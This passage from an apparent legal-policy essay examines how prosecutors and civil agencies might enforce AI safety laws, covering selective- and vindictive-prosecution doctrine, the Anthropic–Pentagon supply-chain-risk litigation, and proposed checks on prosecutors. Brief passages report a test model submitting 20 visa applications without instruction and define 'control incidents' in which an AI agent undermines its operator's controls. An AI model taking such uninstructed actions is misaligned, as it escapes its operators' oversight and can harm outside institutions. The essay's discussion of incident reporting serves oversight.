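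Cryptocurrency shows why that test matters. The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase, a large exchange, in February 2025. Coinbase had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration, which looks bad, but Trump had promised during the campaign to change the government's approach to the whole industry, and the agency also dropped cases against several of Coinbase's competitors. Amazon, Google and Meta gave $1 million each too, but still had to defend major government lawsuits, and Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion in one of them. Donating did not make a company immune, although it may have brought a smaller benefit.

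Officials can also help a company after a conviction. BitMEX, another cryptocurrency exchange, pleaded guilty to lacking an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, and in January 2025 a judge fined it $100 million. Trump pardoned the company two months later. A crime of developing AI without adequate controls would closely resemble BitMEX's, and a president could pardon one developer while his prosecutors pursued another.

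In September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement supporting OpenAI and Microsoft in the New York Times' copyright lawsuit against them. Fischer (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that some congressional Democrats suspected the department of favouring AI companies, partly because it had not consulted the Copyright Office. It was also unusual that no career antitrust lawyer had signed the filing.

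The filing is weak evidence that the department prefers OpenAI to its rivals. Anthropic, Google and Meta have all trained models on copyrighted work, so a ruling that helped OpenAI would help them too. It is better evidence that the department prefers AI developers to publishers. No Republican had joined the letter when Fischer reported on it, so both sides may have partisan motives.

A prosecutor can favour a company most effectively by never opening a case. A developer charged over a false incident report can look for a rival that filed an equally false one and complain of unequal treatment. But if the prosecutor likes both companies and ignores both reports, there is no defendant to complain. Public Citizen's count would not show an abandoned case either, so an administration that never starts an investigation can look more even-handed than one that starts it and gives up. The long decline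 in white-collar prosecutions could reflect a good deal of this favouritism or none, because prosecutors with too few staff also leave cases unopened.

To detect missing cases, researchers need a list of possible violations that does not depend on prosecutors. In securities law, they can check which of the companies that had to correct their published accounts were pursued by the government. AI has had no such list, but California's SB 53 now requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Researchers could compare the companies in those reports with the companies prosecuted, but the law exempts the reports from public records requests. The state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027, so outsiders will be able to see roughly how many incidents occurred but not which companies had them.

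## Whether courts stop politically motivated enforcement

A company that thinks prosecutors charged it for political reasons can ask a judge to dismiss the case, but judges very rarely do. They presume that prosecutors act properly, and the evidence that could rebut the presumption is usually in the government's own files. In August 2026 Anthropic persuaded a judge that the government had punished it for its opinions. But that case concerned a ban on its products rather than a prosecution, and the president and the defense secretary had explained their reasons on social media.

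### Selective prosecution

David Wayte refused to register for the military draft in 1980 and wrote to officials, including the president, to tell them so. Hundreds of thousands of other young men had not registered either. The Justice Department at first prosecuted only men who had reported themselves or whom others had reported, so it mostly charged outspoken opponents of the draft. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed this. A defendant has to show that similar people escaped prosecution and that prosecutors chose him at least partly because of his opinions, not just that they knew their policy would fall mainly on protesters.

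*Wayte* should worry AI developers that publish their own incidents, because it allows prosecutors to pursue mainly those companies, unless the aim is to punish them for publishing.

*United States v. Armstrong* (1996) made it hard for defendants even to look for evidence of a prosecutor's motive. Black defendants charged with dealing crack in Los Angeles suspected that federal prosecutors were leaving white dealers to the state courts, where sentences were shorter. All 24 defendants in the crack cases that the federal public defender's office closed in 1991 were Black. The defence asked for the government's files on how it chose its cases. The Supreme Court refused by eight votes to one, because the defence had not identified anyone of another race whom federal prosecutors could have charged but did not.

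The rule is nearly circular, because defendants often need the files to find the comparison that would entitle them to the files. An AI developer would have the same problem, because California's incident reports are confidential and would not help it find a comparable rival.

There is no reliable count of these motions, but lawyers can list most of the successful ones. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the Supreme Court freed a Chinese laundry owner because San Francisco had refused permits to about 200 Chinese applicants and granted them to nearly everyone else. In 1972 a federal appeals court threw out the conviction of William Steele, who had refused to answer the census in Hawaii. Officials there had prosecuted four people, all active in a movement protesting the census. Steele found six others who had refused quietly, and officials had charged none of them.

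A company that had criticised the government could try Steele's argument, but it would need equally good examples of similar offenders who were not prosecuted. More recent wins have not lasted. In 2024 a judge in California dismissed riot charges against members of a white supremacist group because prosecutors had not charged left-wing militants at the same rallies. An appeals court reinstated the charges within months.

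### Vindictive prosecution

A defendant who claims vindictiveness does not need to find a comparable company that was not prosecuted. In *Blackledge v. Perry* (1974), a North Carolina prisoner convicted of misdemeanour assault used his right to a new trial, and the prosecutor responded by charging him with a felony for the same fight. The Supreme Court held that the danger of retaliation was serious enough to bar the felony charge without proof of the prosecutor's motive.

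The presumption of vindictiveness rarely helps defendants before trial. In *United States v. Goodwin* (1982), a man facing misdemeanour charges asked for a jury trial, and a new prosecutor then obtained a felony indictment. The Supreme Court refused to presume a bad motive, because prosecutors often revise charges as they learn more about a case. A defendant can still win by proving actual vindictiveness with objective evidence. If an AI company challenged an emergency order in court and a prosecutor added felony counts a week later, the timing alone would probably not be enough. The company would need something like an email in which the prosecutor gave the lawsuit as the reason for the new counts.

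The law also tolerates threats that laypeople might well call vindictive. In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), a Kentucky prosecutor told a man accused of forging an $88.30 cheque that he would recommend five years if the man pleaded guilty and seek a mandatory life sentence if he did not. The man went to trial and got life, and the Supreme Court upheld the sentence by five votes to four, treating the threat as part of plea bargaining. Much of the leverage that critics of vague crimes complain about is lawful under that reasoning, because a prosecutor can openly tell a company to settle or face heavier charges if the evidence supports them.

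### Lawsuits over retaliation

Someone who thinks officials used the criminal law to punish their speech can also sue those officials afterwards. William Moore's company made machines that read several lines of an address at once. He spent the 1980s lobbying against the US Postal Service's preference for machines that read a single line. Postal inspectors investigated him, and prosecutors charged him and the company with fraud. A judge acquitted them mid-trial for lack of evidence.

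Moore sued the inspectors. In *Hartman v. Moore* (2006), the Supreme Court held that he had to prove there had been no probable cause for the charges. It reasoned that the inspectors who wanted revenge had not made the decision to prosecute, so Moore needed to show a lack of probable cause to link their motive to that decision. He was still litigating more than twenty years after his acquittal.

In *Hartman v. Moore* (2006), the US Supreme Court held that a person who sues over a retaliatory prosecution must prove there was no probable cause for the charge. *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019) extended this requirement to arrests, with an exception for people who can show that the police usually don't arrest others for the same conduct. Both decisions make the breadth of an offence more important. If an offence covers any "unreasonable" release of an AI model, a prosecutor can find probable cause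 against almost any developer, and the developer's claim of retaliation will usually fail whatever the prosecutor's motive was.

The Court made suing federal officials even harder in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), which held that people cannot sue individual officers for damages over First Amendment retaliation. A federal statute still allows such suits against state officials, so a company would have more recourse against a state's investigators, such as Florida's, than against the FBI.

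Officials can also punish a critic by threatening the critic's business partners. The National Rifle Association (NRA) accused New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of telling insurers that she would overlook unrelated violations if they dropped the NRA as a customer. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this would violate the First Amendment if true. An appeals court ruled in 2025 that the NRA could not collect damages from Vullo, because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. The Supreme Court's decision was still useful to Anthropic in 2026, because the government had told military contractors to stop dealing with the company.

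### The prosecutions of 2025 and 2026

On September 20, 2025, President Trump publicly urged his attorney general to act against several opponents, including James Comey, the former FBI director, and Letitia James, the New York attorney general who had won a civil fraud case against him. Trump had just forced out the US attorney in eastern Virginia, who reportedly thought the evidence against Comey and James was weak. The replacement, Lindsey Halligan, was one of Trump's former personal lawyers and had never worked as a prosecutor. Within three weeks she had obtained indictments of Comey for lying to Congress and of James for mortgage fraud. Both denied the charges and asked the courts to dismiss them as vindictive.

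A judge dismissed both cases on November 24, 2025, holding that Halligan's appointment was unlawful and that the indictments she had obtained were therefore invalid. No court decided the vindictiveness motions, so neither case is a precedent about motive. If a properly appointed prosecutor had signed the indictments, Comey and James would have had to prove vindictiveness, although a president's written demand for charges is unusually good evidence of it.

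The judge left prosecutors free to seek new indictments. Two grand juries refused to indict James in December, and the Justice Department appealed the dismissals. Comey's lawyers argued that the time limit on his charges had run out. In April 2026 prosecutors in North Carolina brought an unrelated case against Comey over a photograph of seashells arranged to read "86 47". They called the photograph a threat to the president.

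A judge did examine the government's motive in the case of Kilmar Abrego Garcia. The administration had deported him to El Salvador in March 2025 despite a court order, and he sued successfully to come back. When he returned in June, prosecutors charged him with smuggling migrants, based on a 2022 traffic stop in Tennessee after which the police had let him go. In October 2025 the judge found a "realistic likelihood of vindictiveness", citing in part a television interview in which Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, had linked the investigation to the deportation lawsuit. The finding required the government to explain why it had brought the charges and entitled the defence to documents and testimony on that question, which almost no defendant gets.

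Grand juries have blocked some cases before a judge could consider them. In the past, they almost never refused to indict. In 2010 federal prosecutors pursued about 162,000 cases, and grand juries declined to indict in 11. But grand jurors in Washington rejected a series of cases during the 2025 federal crackdown on crime there. In February 2026 they refused to charge six Democratic members of Congress who had made a video telling soldiers they could disobey illegal orders.

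An AI company should not count on the same protection, because grand jurors can judge a video much more easily than a containment test.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The U.S. government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 is the best-documented case of alleged political retaliation against an AI developer. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had granted the company a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

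That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet control weapons reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made similar arguments in an essay and a newspaper interview. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, criticised AI companies that "won't allow you to fight wars".

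On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He warned Anthropic to be helpful during that period or face "major civil and criminal consequences", but did not name a crime.

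A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and forbade any company doing business with the military from doing business with Anthropic. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Nobody had accused Anthropic of an offence, but a company might suffer the same kind of loss from an indictment.

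The Pentagon issued formal designations in March under two procurement statutes. Congress assigned challenges under each statute to a different court, so on March 9 Anthropic filed one case in San Francisco and another in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

### The evidence that decided the San Francisco case

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, on March 26, and ruled for the company on August 27. She decided the case without a trial because she found no real dispute about the important facts.

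To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government did not dispute that its response would deter people. It argued that refusing a contract term is not speech, but Lin pointed out that Anthropic had also explained its refusal in public, on a matter of great public concern.

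The officials' own words established the motive more than any other evidence did. In his post, Hegseth complained about the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and ideology. The only written analysis behind the designation was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the company had become a greater risk partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* (Calvert, 2026), a commentary on the earlier March ruling, describes the two men as hoisted on their own petard, since they could simply have ended the contract and moved on.

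Once Anthropic had shown this much, the government had to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway. It said that Anthropic might sabotage Claude during a military operation, but the government's own conduct did not fit that fear. Two days after writing his memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "I think we are very close here". In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its newest model. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act also implied that the military needed Claude.

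The timing was also suspicious. Michael dated his memorandum March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The government's files recorded no earlier concern that Anthropic was a supply chain risk.

The technical evidence hurt the government's case just as much. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic's staff testified that the company cannot access a model once the military has installed it, that an installed model does not change, and that the Pentagon tests each replacement before using it. The government offered nothing to contradict them and said instead that it was worried about future versions of Claude.

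Lin's due process ruling also depended on the government's mistake about access to installed models. The government had publicly labelled Anthropic a threat and barred it from federal work without telling it why or letting it respond. A short exchange of letters might have corrected the mistake. Officials can act without notice or a response in an emergency, but an emergency is hard to reconcile with the six months the Pentagon had given itself to stop using Claude.

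Lin also found that the designation exceeded the statute, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts rather than open disagreement about a contract. The regulations required a risk assessment from the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who held a different post, wrote it. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business.

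Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for agencies that had taken no final action. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) reports that Lin's order cancelled the designation, the ban on contractors and the instructions of nine agencies, but left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere.

### The government's case

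The government's strongest argument was that it had reacted to Anthropic's refusal, and would have reacted the same way to a private one. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without reprisal. Hegseth had also threatened on February 24, two days before Amodei's public refusal, to impose the designation unless Anthropic accepted his terms.

Lin answered that the dispute was already in the newspapers by then. She also noted that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation by signing, because government lawyers had said they feared secret tampering whatever the contract allowed. The chronology seems more ambiguous than she allowed. But the government's version has a different problem, because a genuine fear of sabotage would not disappear when the suspected saboteur signed a contract.

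The military did have reasons to be uneasy about its supplier. Michael said Anthropic had suggested that officials would have to call the company in real time for permission to exceed its limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the military's use of Claude in one operation, although Amodei later said the company had no objection. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers at a July hearing called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque". According to Lawfare, their underlying worry was that undisclosed guardrails might put the company's private moral views ahead of soldiers' safety.

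That worry is reasonable, since nobody can fully inspect what a large model has learned. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models. The only difference it could cite was that it no longer trusted Anthropic, partly because of what the company had said in public. When Lin asked whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

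### The contrary ruling in Washington

The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the beginning. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm but gave more weight to the danger of managing the military's AI purchases "during an active military conflict".

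On September 25 the panel ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that continued use of Claude was a national security risk within the meaning of the statute (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). It also considered balancing the risks of a new technology to be the secretary's job (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The panel found no violation of Anthropic's right to free speech or due process (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, 2026, a summary of the San Francisco case).

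| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | Measures blocked on March 26 | Request to suspend the designation refused on April 8 |
| Decision | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, September 25 |
| Free speech | Violated | Not violated |
| Due process | Violated | Not violated |
| Appeals | Ninth Circuit case still open in October | Request for a rehearing undecided on November 20 |

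The different statutes explain only part of the disagreement, because the constitutional questions were much the same. The judges also saw different causes for the designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the Washington panel's April order, which already attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms. Lin attributed it to Anthropic's public criticism. If judges who know about the same public insults can disagree about motive, a company with only circumstantial evidence has little reason to be confident of proving it.

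On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Frazier objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower one (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026).

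The full D.C. Circuit may well agree to hear Anthropic's case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. The government's appeal against Lin's March order is on hold in the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, until the Washington case ends. Lee and colleagues expected Lin's final judgment to replace that order, which would require the government to file a new appeal.

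A court has ruled that the government retaliated against Anthropic, but a designation still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, and both will stand until a higher court intervenes.

### If the government had said nothing

If the president had posted nothing on February 27 and had privately asked the attorney general to find a crime at Anthropic, the company would have lacked most of the advantages it had in San Francisco.

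Had the government opened a criminal investigation, Anthropic might not have known about it for months, and could not have demanded an explanation once it found out. A court reviewing a civil agency's decision can require the agency to produce the documents behind it, which is how Anthropic obtained Michael's memorandum. Prosecutors do not have to justify an investigation in this way, and grand jury proceedings are secret.

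Anthropic could have asked a judge to cancel a subpoena. The Supreme Court said in *R. Enterprises* (1991) that grand juries may not choose targets out of malice or to harass them. But the judge would start by presuming that the grand jury was acting properly. If the company lost, it would normally have to disobey the subpoena and be held in contempt before it could appeal.

Some recipients of subpoenas have recently won in court. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston cancelled a Justice Department subpoena to Boston Children's Hospital for records of transgender patients, after concluding that the department's real aim was to stop gender-related treatment. In March 2026 the chief federal trial judge in Washington threw out grand jury subpoenas to the Federal Reserve, after finding that prosecutors were using them to pressure its chair, Jerome Powell. These rulings show that judges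 will sometimes act before anyone is charged. But in both disputes the administration had publicly declared its hostility, and the president had spent months demanding that Powell cut interest rates.

A lawsuit to stop the investigation would probably fail. Federal courts generally refuse to block a prosecution before it begins, because the defendant can raise the same objections after the indictment. Raising them then would do little to protect a company that would suffer most of its losses from the indictment itself.

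Once charged, Anthropic could argue that the prosecution was selective or vindictive. It would need to point to a comparable developer that prosecutors had not charged, or prove the motive directly, and the government would resist handing over anything that might contain evidence of either. In the San Francisco case, Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted without the retaliatory motive, but in a criminal case the burden would remain on Anthropic unless it first produced enough evidence to make a judge suspicious, as Abrego Garcia did.

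The most likely source of such evidence is someone inside the government. The head of the criminal division in the Nashville prosecutor's office resigned on the day a grand jury indicted Abrego Garcia, and the Virginia prosecutor who lost his job before the Comey indictment had reportedly told superiors the case was weak. Departures like these give defence lawyers names to ask about, but they require officials willing to lose their jobs. They are also less likely when the law is vague, because a prosecutor who can honestly say the charge might succeed has less reason to resign.

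Many companies would settle before a court ruled. In 2025 President Trump issued or threatened executive orders against large law firms that had employed or represented his opponents. Four firms sued, and all four won in the trial courts. Nine others made deals with him, promising a total of about $940 million in free legal work. These nine knew how to litigate and had a strong case, but they were afraid of losing clients while they waited for a judgment.

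Anthropic's lawsuit reached final judgment six months after the president's post, which is fast for a federal case, and Lin's early order protected the company for most of that time. The target of a criminal investigation has no equivalent protection. An investigation can last for years, and prosecutors who close one do not have to explain why they opened it.

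## Narrower crimes, civil enforcement and checks on prosecutors

Because courts do so little to protect the target of a criminal investigation, one response is to keep most AI safety rules out of criminal law. Congress would make it a crime to lie to a regulator or defy a specific order, and would leave careless testing and unreasonable releases to civil penalties and injunctions. The FRONTIER Act already comes close to this approach.

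Both crimes are narrow because a prosecutor has to start from a particular report or order. But a crime of defying orders is only as narrow as the power to issue them, and a defendant may not get to argue that the order was unlawful. During the Second World War, Congress let an official set maximum prices and made it a crime to exceed them willfully. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Boston meat dealers although they could not challenge the price limits at their trial. The law required them to bring any challenge earlier, in a special court with a short deadline. A bill that makes it a crime to defy an AI safety order should therefore guarantee a prompt hearing before a judge or let the defendant contest the order at trial.

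The middle position also assumes that officials would find civil power harder to abuse than criminal power, and the evidence for this is mixed.

### How civil enforcement differs

| | Criminal case | Federal civil enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Beyond reasonable doubt | More likely than not |
| Jury | Available for any serious charge | Often available when the government seeks penalties, but not for an injunction |
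| Searches | Subpoenas, plus search warrants on probable cause | Demands for documents and testimony, usually without a physical search |
| Personal risk | Prison and a criminal record | Penalties and sometimes a ban from the industry |
| Speed | Often years of investigation before charges | Sometimes an injunction or agency order within days |
| Judicial review | Little before indictment | Little during an investigation, but more access to the agency's reasons and files afterwards |

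A civil agency can start an investigation as easily as a prosecutor can. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court said an agency may investigate merely because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law. But the agency normally can't search an engineer's home and take her phone.

A company has better tools for defending itself in a civil case than in a criminal one. It can ask for an early ruling on the evidence, and it can usually demand documents from the government and question officials under oath. It also has a stronger claim to a jury since *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for securities fraud through its own in-house judges. However, the jury decides only whether the company is liable, and a judge can set the penalty.

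Kenneth Mann identified the main danger of civil enforcement in *Punitive Civil Sanctions* (1992). Legislatures had created civil penalties meant to punish, some of them harsher than the criminal fines for the same conduct, without giving defendants the protections of a criminal trial. Mann proposed keeping these penalties, shrinking criminal law, and developing stronger procedures for the punitive civil cases that would replace it. Courts have mostly declined to require stronger procedures on their own, because they accept a legislature's "civil" label unless there is very clear proof that the penalty is criminal. If Congress wants a higher standard of proof for a penalty of $10 million a day, it will have to write one into the statute.

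Darryl Brown argued in *Criminal Law's Unfortunate Triumph Over Administrative Law* (2011) that Americans often use criminal law for work that regulators could do better, partly because they distrust regulators. An inspector can visit a company before anything goes wrong, explain what is missing and come back to check, whereas a prosecutor usually arrives after the harm. This advantage matters for AI because nobody has settled which tests are adequate. But it depends on having inspectors who understand frontier models, and Congress has not created an agency to employ them.

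Brown's and Mann's arguments fit together if Congress gives regulators more power to prevent harm and gives companies more protection when regulators punish.

A civil case could also give the government much less leverage. The hypothetical company from the earlier section would pay up to $3.05 billion to avoid an indictment. If a civil lawsuit cost it only $100 million in lost business, it would pay at most $200 million to avoid the suit, even if the lower standard of proof doubled the government's chance of winning to 20%.

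Large daily penalties could undo much of this benefit. At $10 million a day, a 300-day violation would cost $3 billion, and the settlement limit would rise to $700 million.

### Civil power as a political weapon

Officials have used civil powers against political opponents, which does not require a broad criminal law. The measures against Anthropic in 2026 came from procurement law. In a case of ordinary civil enforcement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents in May 2025 from Media Matters, a liberal group that had reported on advertisements appearing beside extremist posts on X. A federal judge blocked the demand that August, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's journalism. Media Matters said it had already held back some of its reporting by then.

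A civil agency can also bargain with approvals a company needs. In June 2025 the FTC let Omnicom, an advertising company, buy its rival Interpublic on condition that the merged business would not steer clients' money away from publishers because of their politics. The commission justified the condition as a way to prevent collusion. But a company that wants to close a merger quickly has little reason to challenge such a condition in court.

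These examples make it hard to claim that civil power is less prone to abuse than criminal power. The stronger argument for civil enforcement is that a wrongly targeted company loses less and has a better chance of seeing the government's files. Media Matters got a ruling within about three months, and nobody there risked prison.

### The White House reporting directive

The Trump administration's first attempt to make AI companies report incidents had no clear basis in civil or criminal law. At the end of September 2026, President Trump formed a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, the force's leaders announced that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents and repair the harm. They told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) that the "notification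 and remediation process is not optional" (*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

Their statement cited no statute and specified no penalty. It referred to companies' "obligations" and to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, which is nonbinding, although Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the directive as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI firms.

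A president can tell federal agencies what to do, but he generally needs authority from Congress to impose duties on private companies. The Supreme Court held in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills without such authority. A 2022 federal law requires some companies to report cyber incidents, but it concerns attacks on their own systems. In the visa episode nobody attacked Anthropic, and the State Department said its systems had not been compromised.

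The Defense Production Act would be a more promising basis for the directive. President Biden used it in 2023 to require developers to report on their most powerful models, and Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. The Act makes willful refusal a crime, so invoking it would have made the directive enforceable, although critics of Biden's order doubted that the Act authorized such requirements. Without this or similar authority, a company could legally ignore the directive, but it could still commit a crime by lying in a report it chose to file.

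Companies have other reasons to obey. The force's leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memorandum behind Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael would also build the system companies use to report breaches and other incidents. Anthropic must therefore decide how candid to be with an official who, a federal judge had found only weeks earlier, was retaliating against it. The force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on October 15.

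The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices that were much more precise. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), they define a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the controls its operator put in place, even if nobody outside the company is affected. They also define a near-miss and recommend that companies keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what the agent did. Definitions like these would be a reasonable starting point for a civil reporting duty.

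Hoefer points out that a candid report can reveal what engineers knew and when, which is valuable to prosecutors as well as to other safety teams. Administration officials soon took a similar view. At a meeting on November 12, they urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months because the threat of enforcement might discourage reporting, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026).

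The government went from warning companies to offering them leniency in five weeks, with no change in the law. The leniency may be good policy, but it came from an unpublished recommendation that would not stop a state from suing. The 2022 cyber law gives companies firmer protection, because it restricts the government's use of the reports they submit in enforcement and keeps those reports out of evidence. Congress could do the same for AI, while still letting prosecutors use independent evidence and charge anyone who lied.

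### The Take It Down Act

Congress has already divided criminal and civil enforcement in roughly this way for sexual images. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms have a civil duty to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC enforces that duty and can seek penalties.

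*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) recommends identifying the harm precisely and regulating whoever is best placed to prevent it. The Act is a fairly good example of this approach. A platform can tell when 48 hours have passed much more easily than a developer can tell whether a model is reasonably safe.

Critics feared that the FTC would enforce the duty selectively. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had long wanted image abuse to be a federal crime, warned that platforms allied with the administration might ignore requests while disfavoured ones faced investigation. Trump added to these fears when he told Congress that he would use the law for himself, claiming that nobody was treated worse online.

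The removal duty took effect in May 2026, and that month the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directs victims to a complaint site if a platform has not removed an image or responded after 48 hours. This mild start offers little support for the critics' prediction, but it doesn't refute it either, because we can't tell much from a dozen letters without knowing which platforms drew the most complaints.

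The complaint site could provide that comparison. If the FTC published the number of valid complaints about each platform, how often the platform missed the deadline and what the FTC did about it, outsiders could see whether the agency was treating political allies more leniently. X would be an obvious platform to check, given the scandal over Grok's deepfakes and Elon Musk's ties to the administration.

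Another FTC case shows that a civil settlement can make prosecutions harder. In 2025, under older law, the commission settled with Aylo, which runs Pornhub, over its failure to block child sexual abuse material. Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn* (2025) warned that the settlement could help accused offenders go free. Courts admit evidence from platforms' own searches because private companies don't need warrants. If the government requires the search, a defendant can argue that the platform was acting as the government's agent. An AI developer that settled a case by promising to scan users' chats could create the same problem.

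### Two threats and eight checks

Whichever route Congress chooses, some crimes will remain, and the prosecutors who enforce them will need checks. One danger is an overzealous prosecutor who wants a famous case or believes too strongly in a weak one, and whose superiors would stop the case if they looked closely. The other is a government that controls its prosecutors and wants a case brought for political reasons. Checks that rely on superiors help only with the first danger. The ratings below are judgements, since hardly anyone has tested these checks on AI cases.

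| Check | Against an overzealous prosecutor | Against a government that controls prosecutors | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express mental state | Strong | Moderate | Some careless people escape punishment |
| Written warning | Strong | Weak | Delay when harm is urgent |
| Referral by technical body | Strong | Weak without real independence | The body can protect guilty companies |
| Approval by career prosecutors | Strong | Weak | Slower cases |
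| Advance opinions | Moderate | Weak | Delay and exposure of secrets |
| Published criteria and reasons | Moderate | Moderate | Harm to companies never charged |
| Repayment of legal fees | Weak | Weak | Fewer difficult but justified cases |
| Limits on parallel cases | Moderate | May backfire | Loss of a second enforcer |

### Mental states and written warnings

A legislature can state the required mental state for every element of a crime, so that judges don't have to guess. To convict an executive of releasing a model in defiance of an AI safety order, a prosecutor might have to prove that the executive knew about the order, knew that it covered the model and knew that the release would violate it. Ohio has gone further than most states with a 2014 law that makes a new offence void if the legislature does not specify a mental state.

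In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), a case about doctors convicted of prescribing opioids unlawfully, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove that a doctor knew the prescriptions were unauthorised or intended them to be. A similar rule for AI would block cases against people who honestly misunderstood their duties. It would also protect some careless people, though not those guilty of willful blindness.

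The Justice Department's December guidance already directs prosecutors to look for willful participation and willful blindness after an AI incident, Smalley reported. Officials can withdraw guidance, but if a statute makes a mental state an element of the crime, prosecutors must still prove it to a judge and jury. A statutory requirement therefore gives defendants some protection even against a hostile government, though it does much less for a company that settles before trial.

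The law could require a prosecutor or regulator to tell a company in writing what it was doing wrong, and give it time to stop, before bringing charges. Texas's AI law has a civil version, which gives companies 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. A warning protects a developer that misread a new rule. It also makes a later charge easier to prove, because the company can no longer plead ignorance.

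The federal food and drug statute requires officials to give people notice and a chance to respond before referring them for prosecution, but the Supreme Court held in *Dotterweich* that prosecutors could proceed even if officials had not done so. For a warning requirement to bind prosecutors, Congress would need to make the warning a condition of the charge.

Sixty days is also far too long if a model is attacking hospitals. A sensible rule would exempt emergencies. It would also exempt deliberate lies, since people already know not to falsify a test report. A warning offers little protection against a hostile government, because courts usually refuse to review warning letters and an official can choose to send them only to companies he dislikes.

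### Experts and career prosecutors

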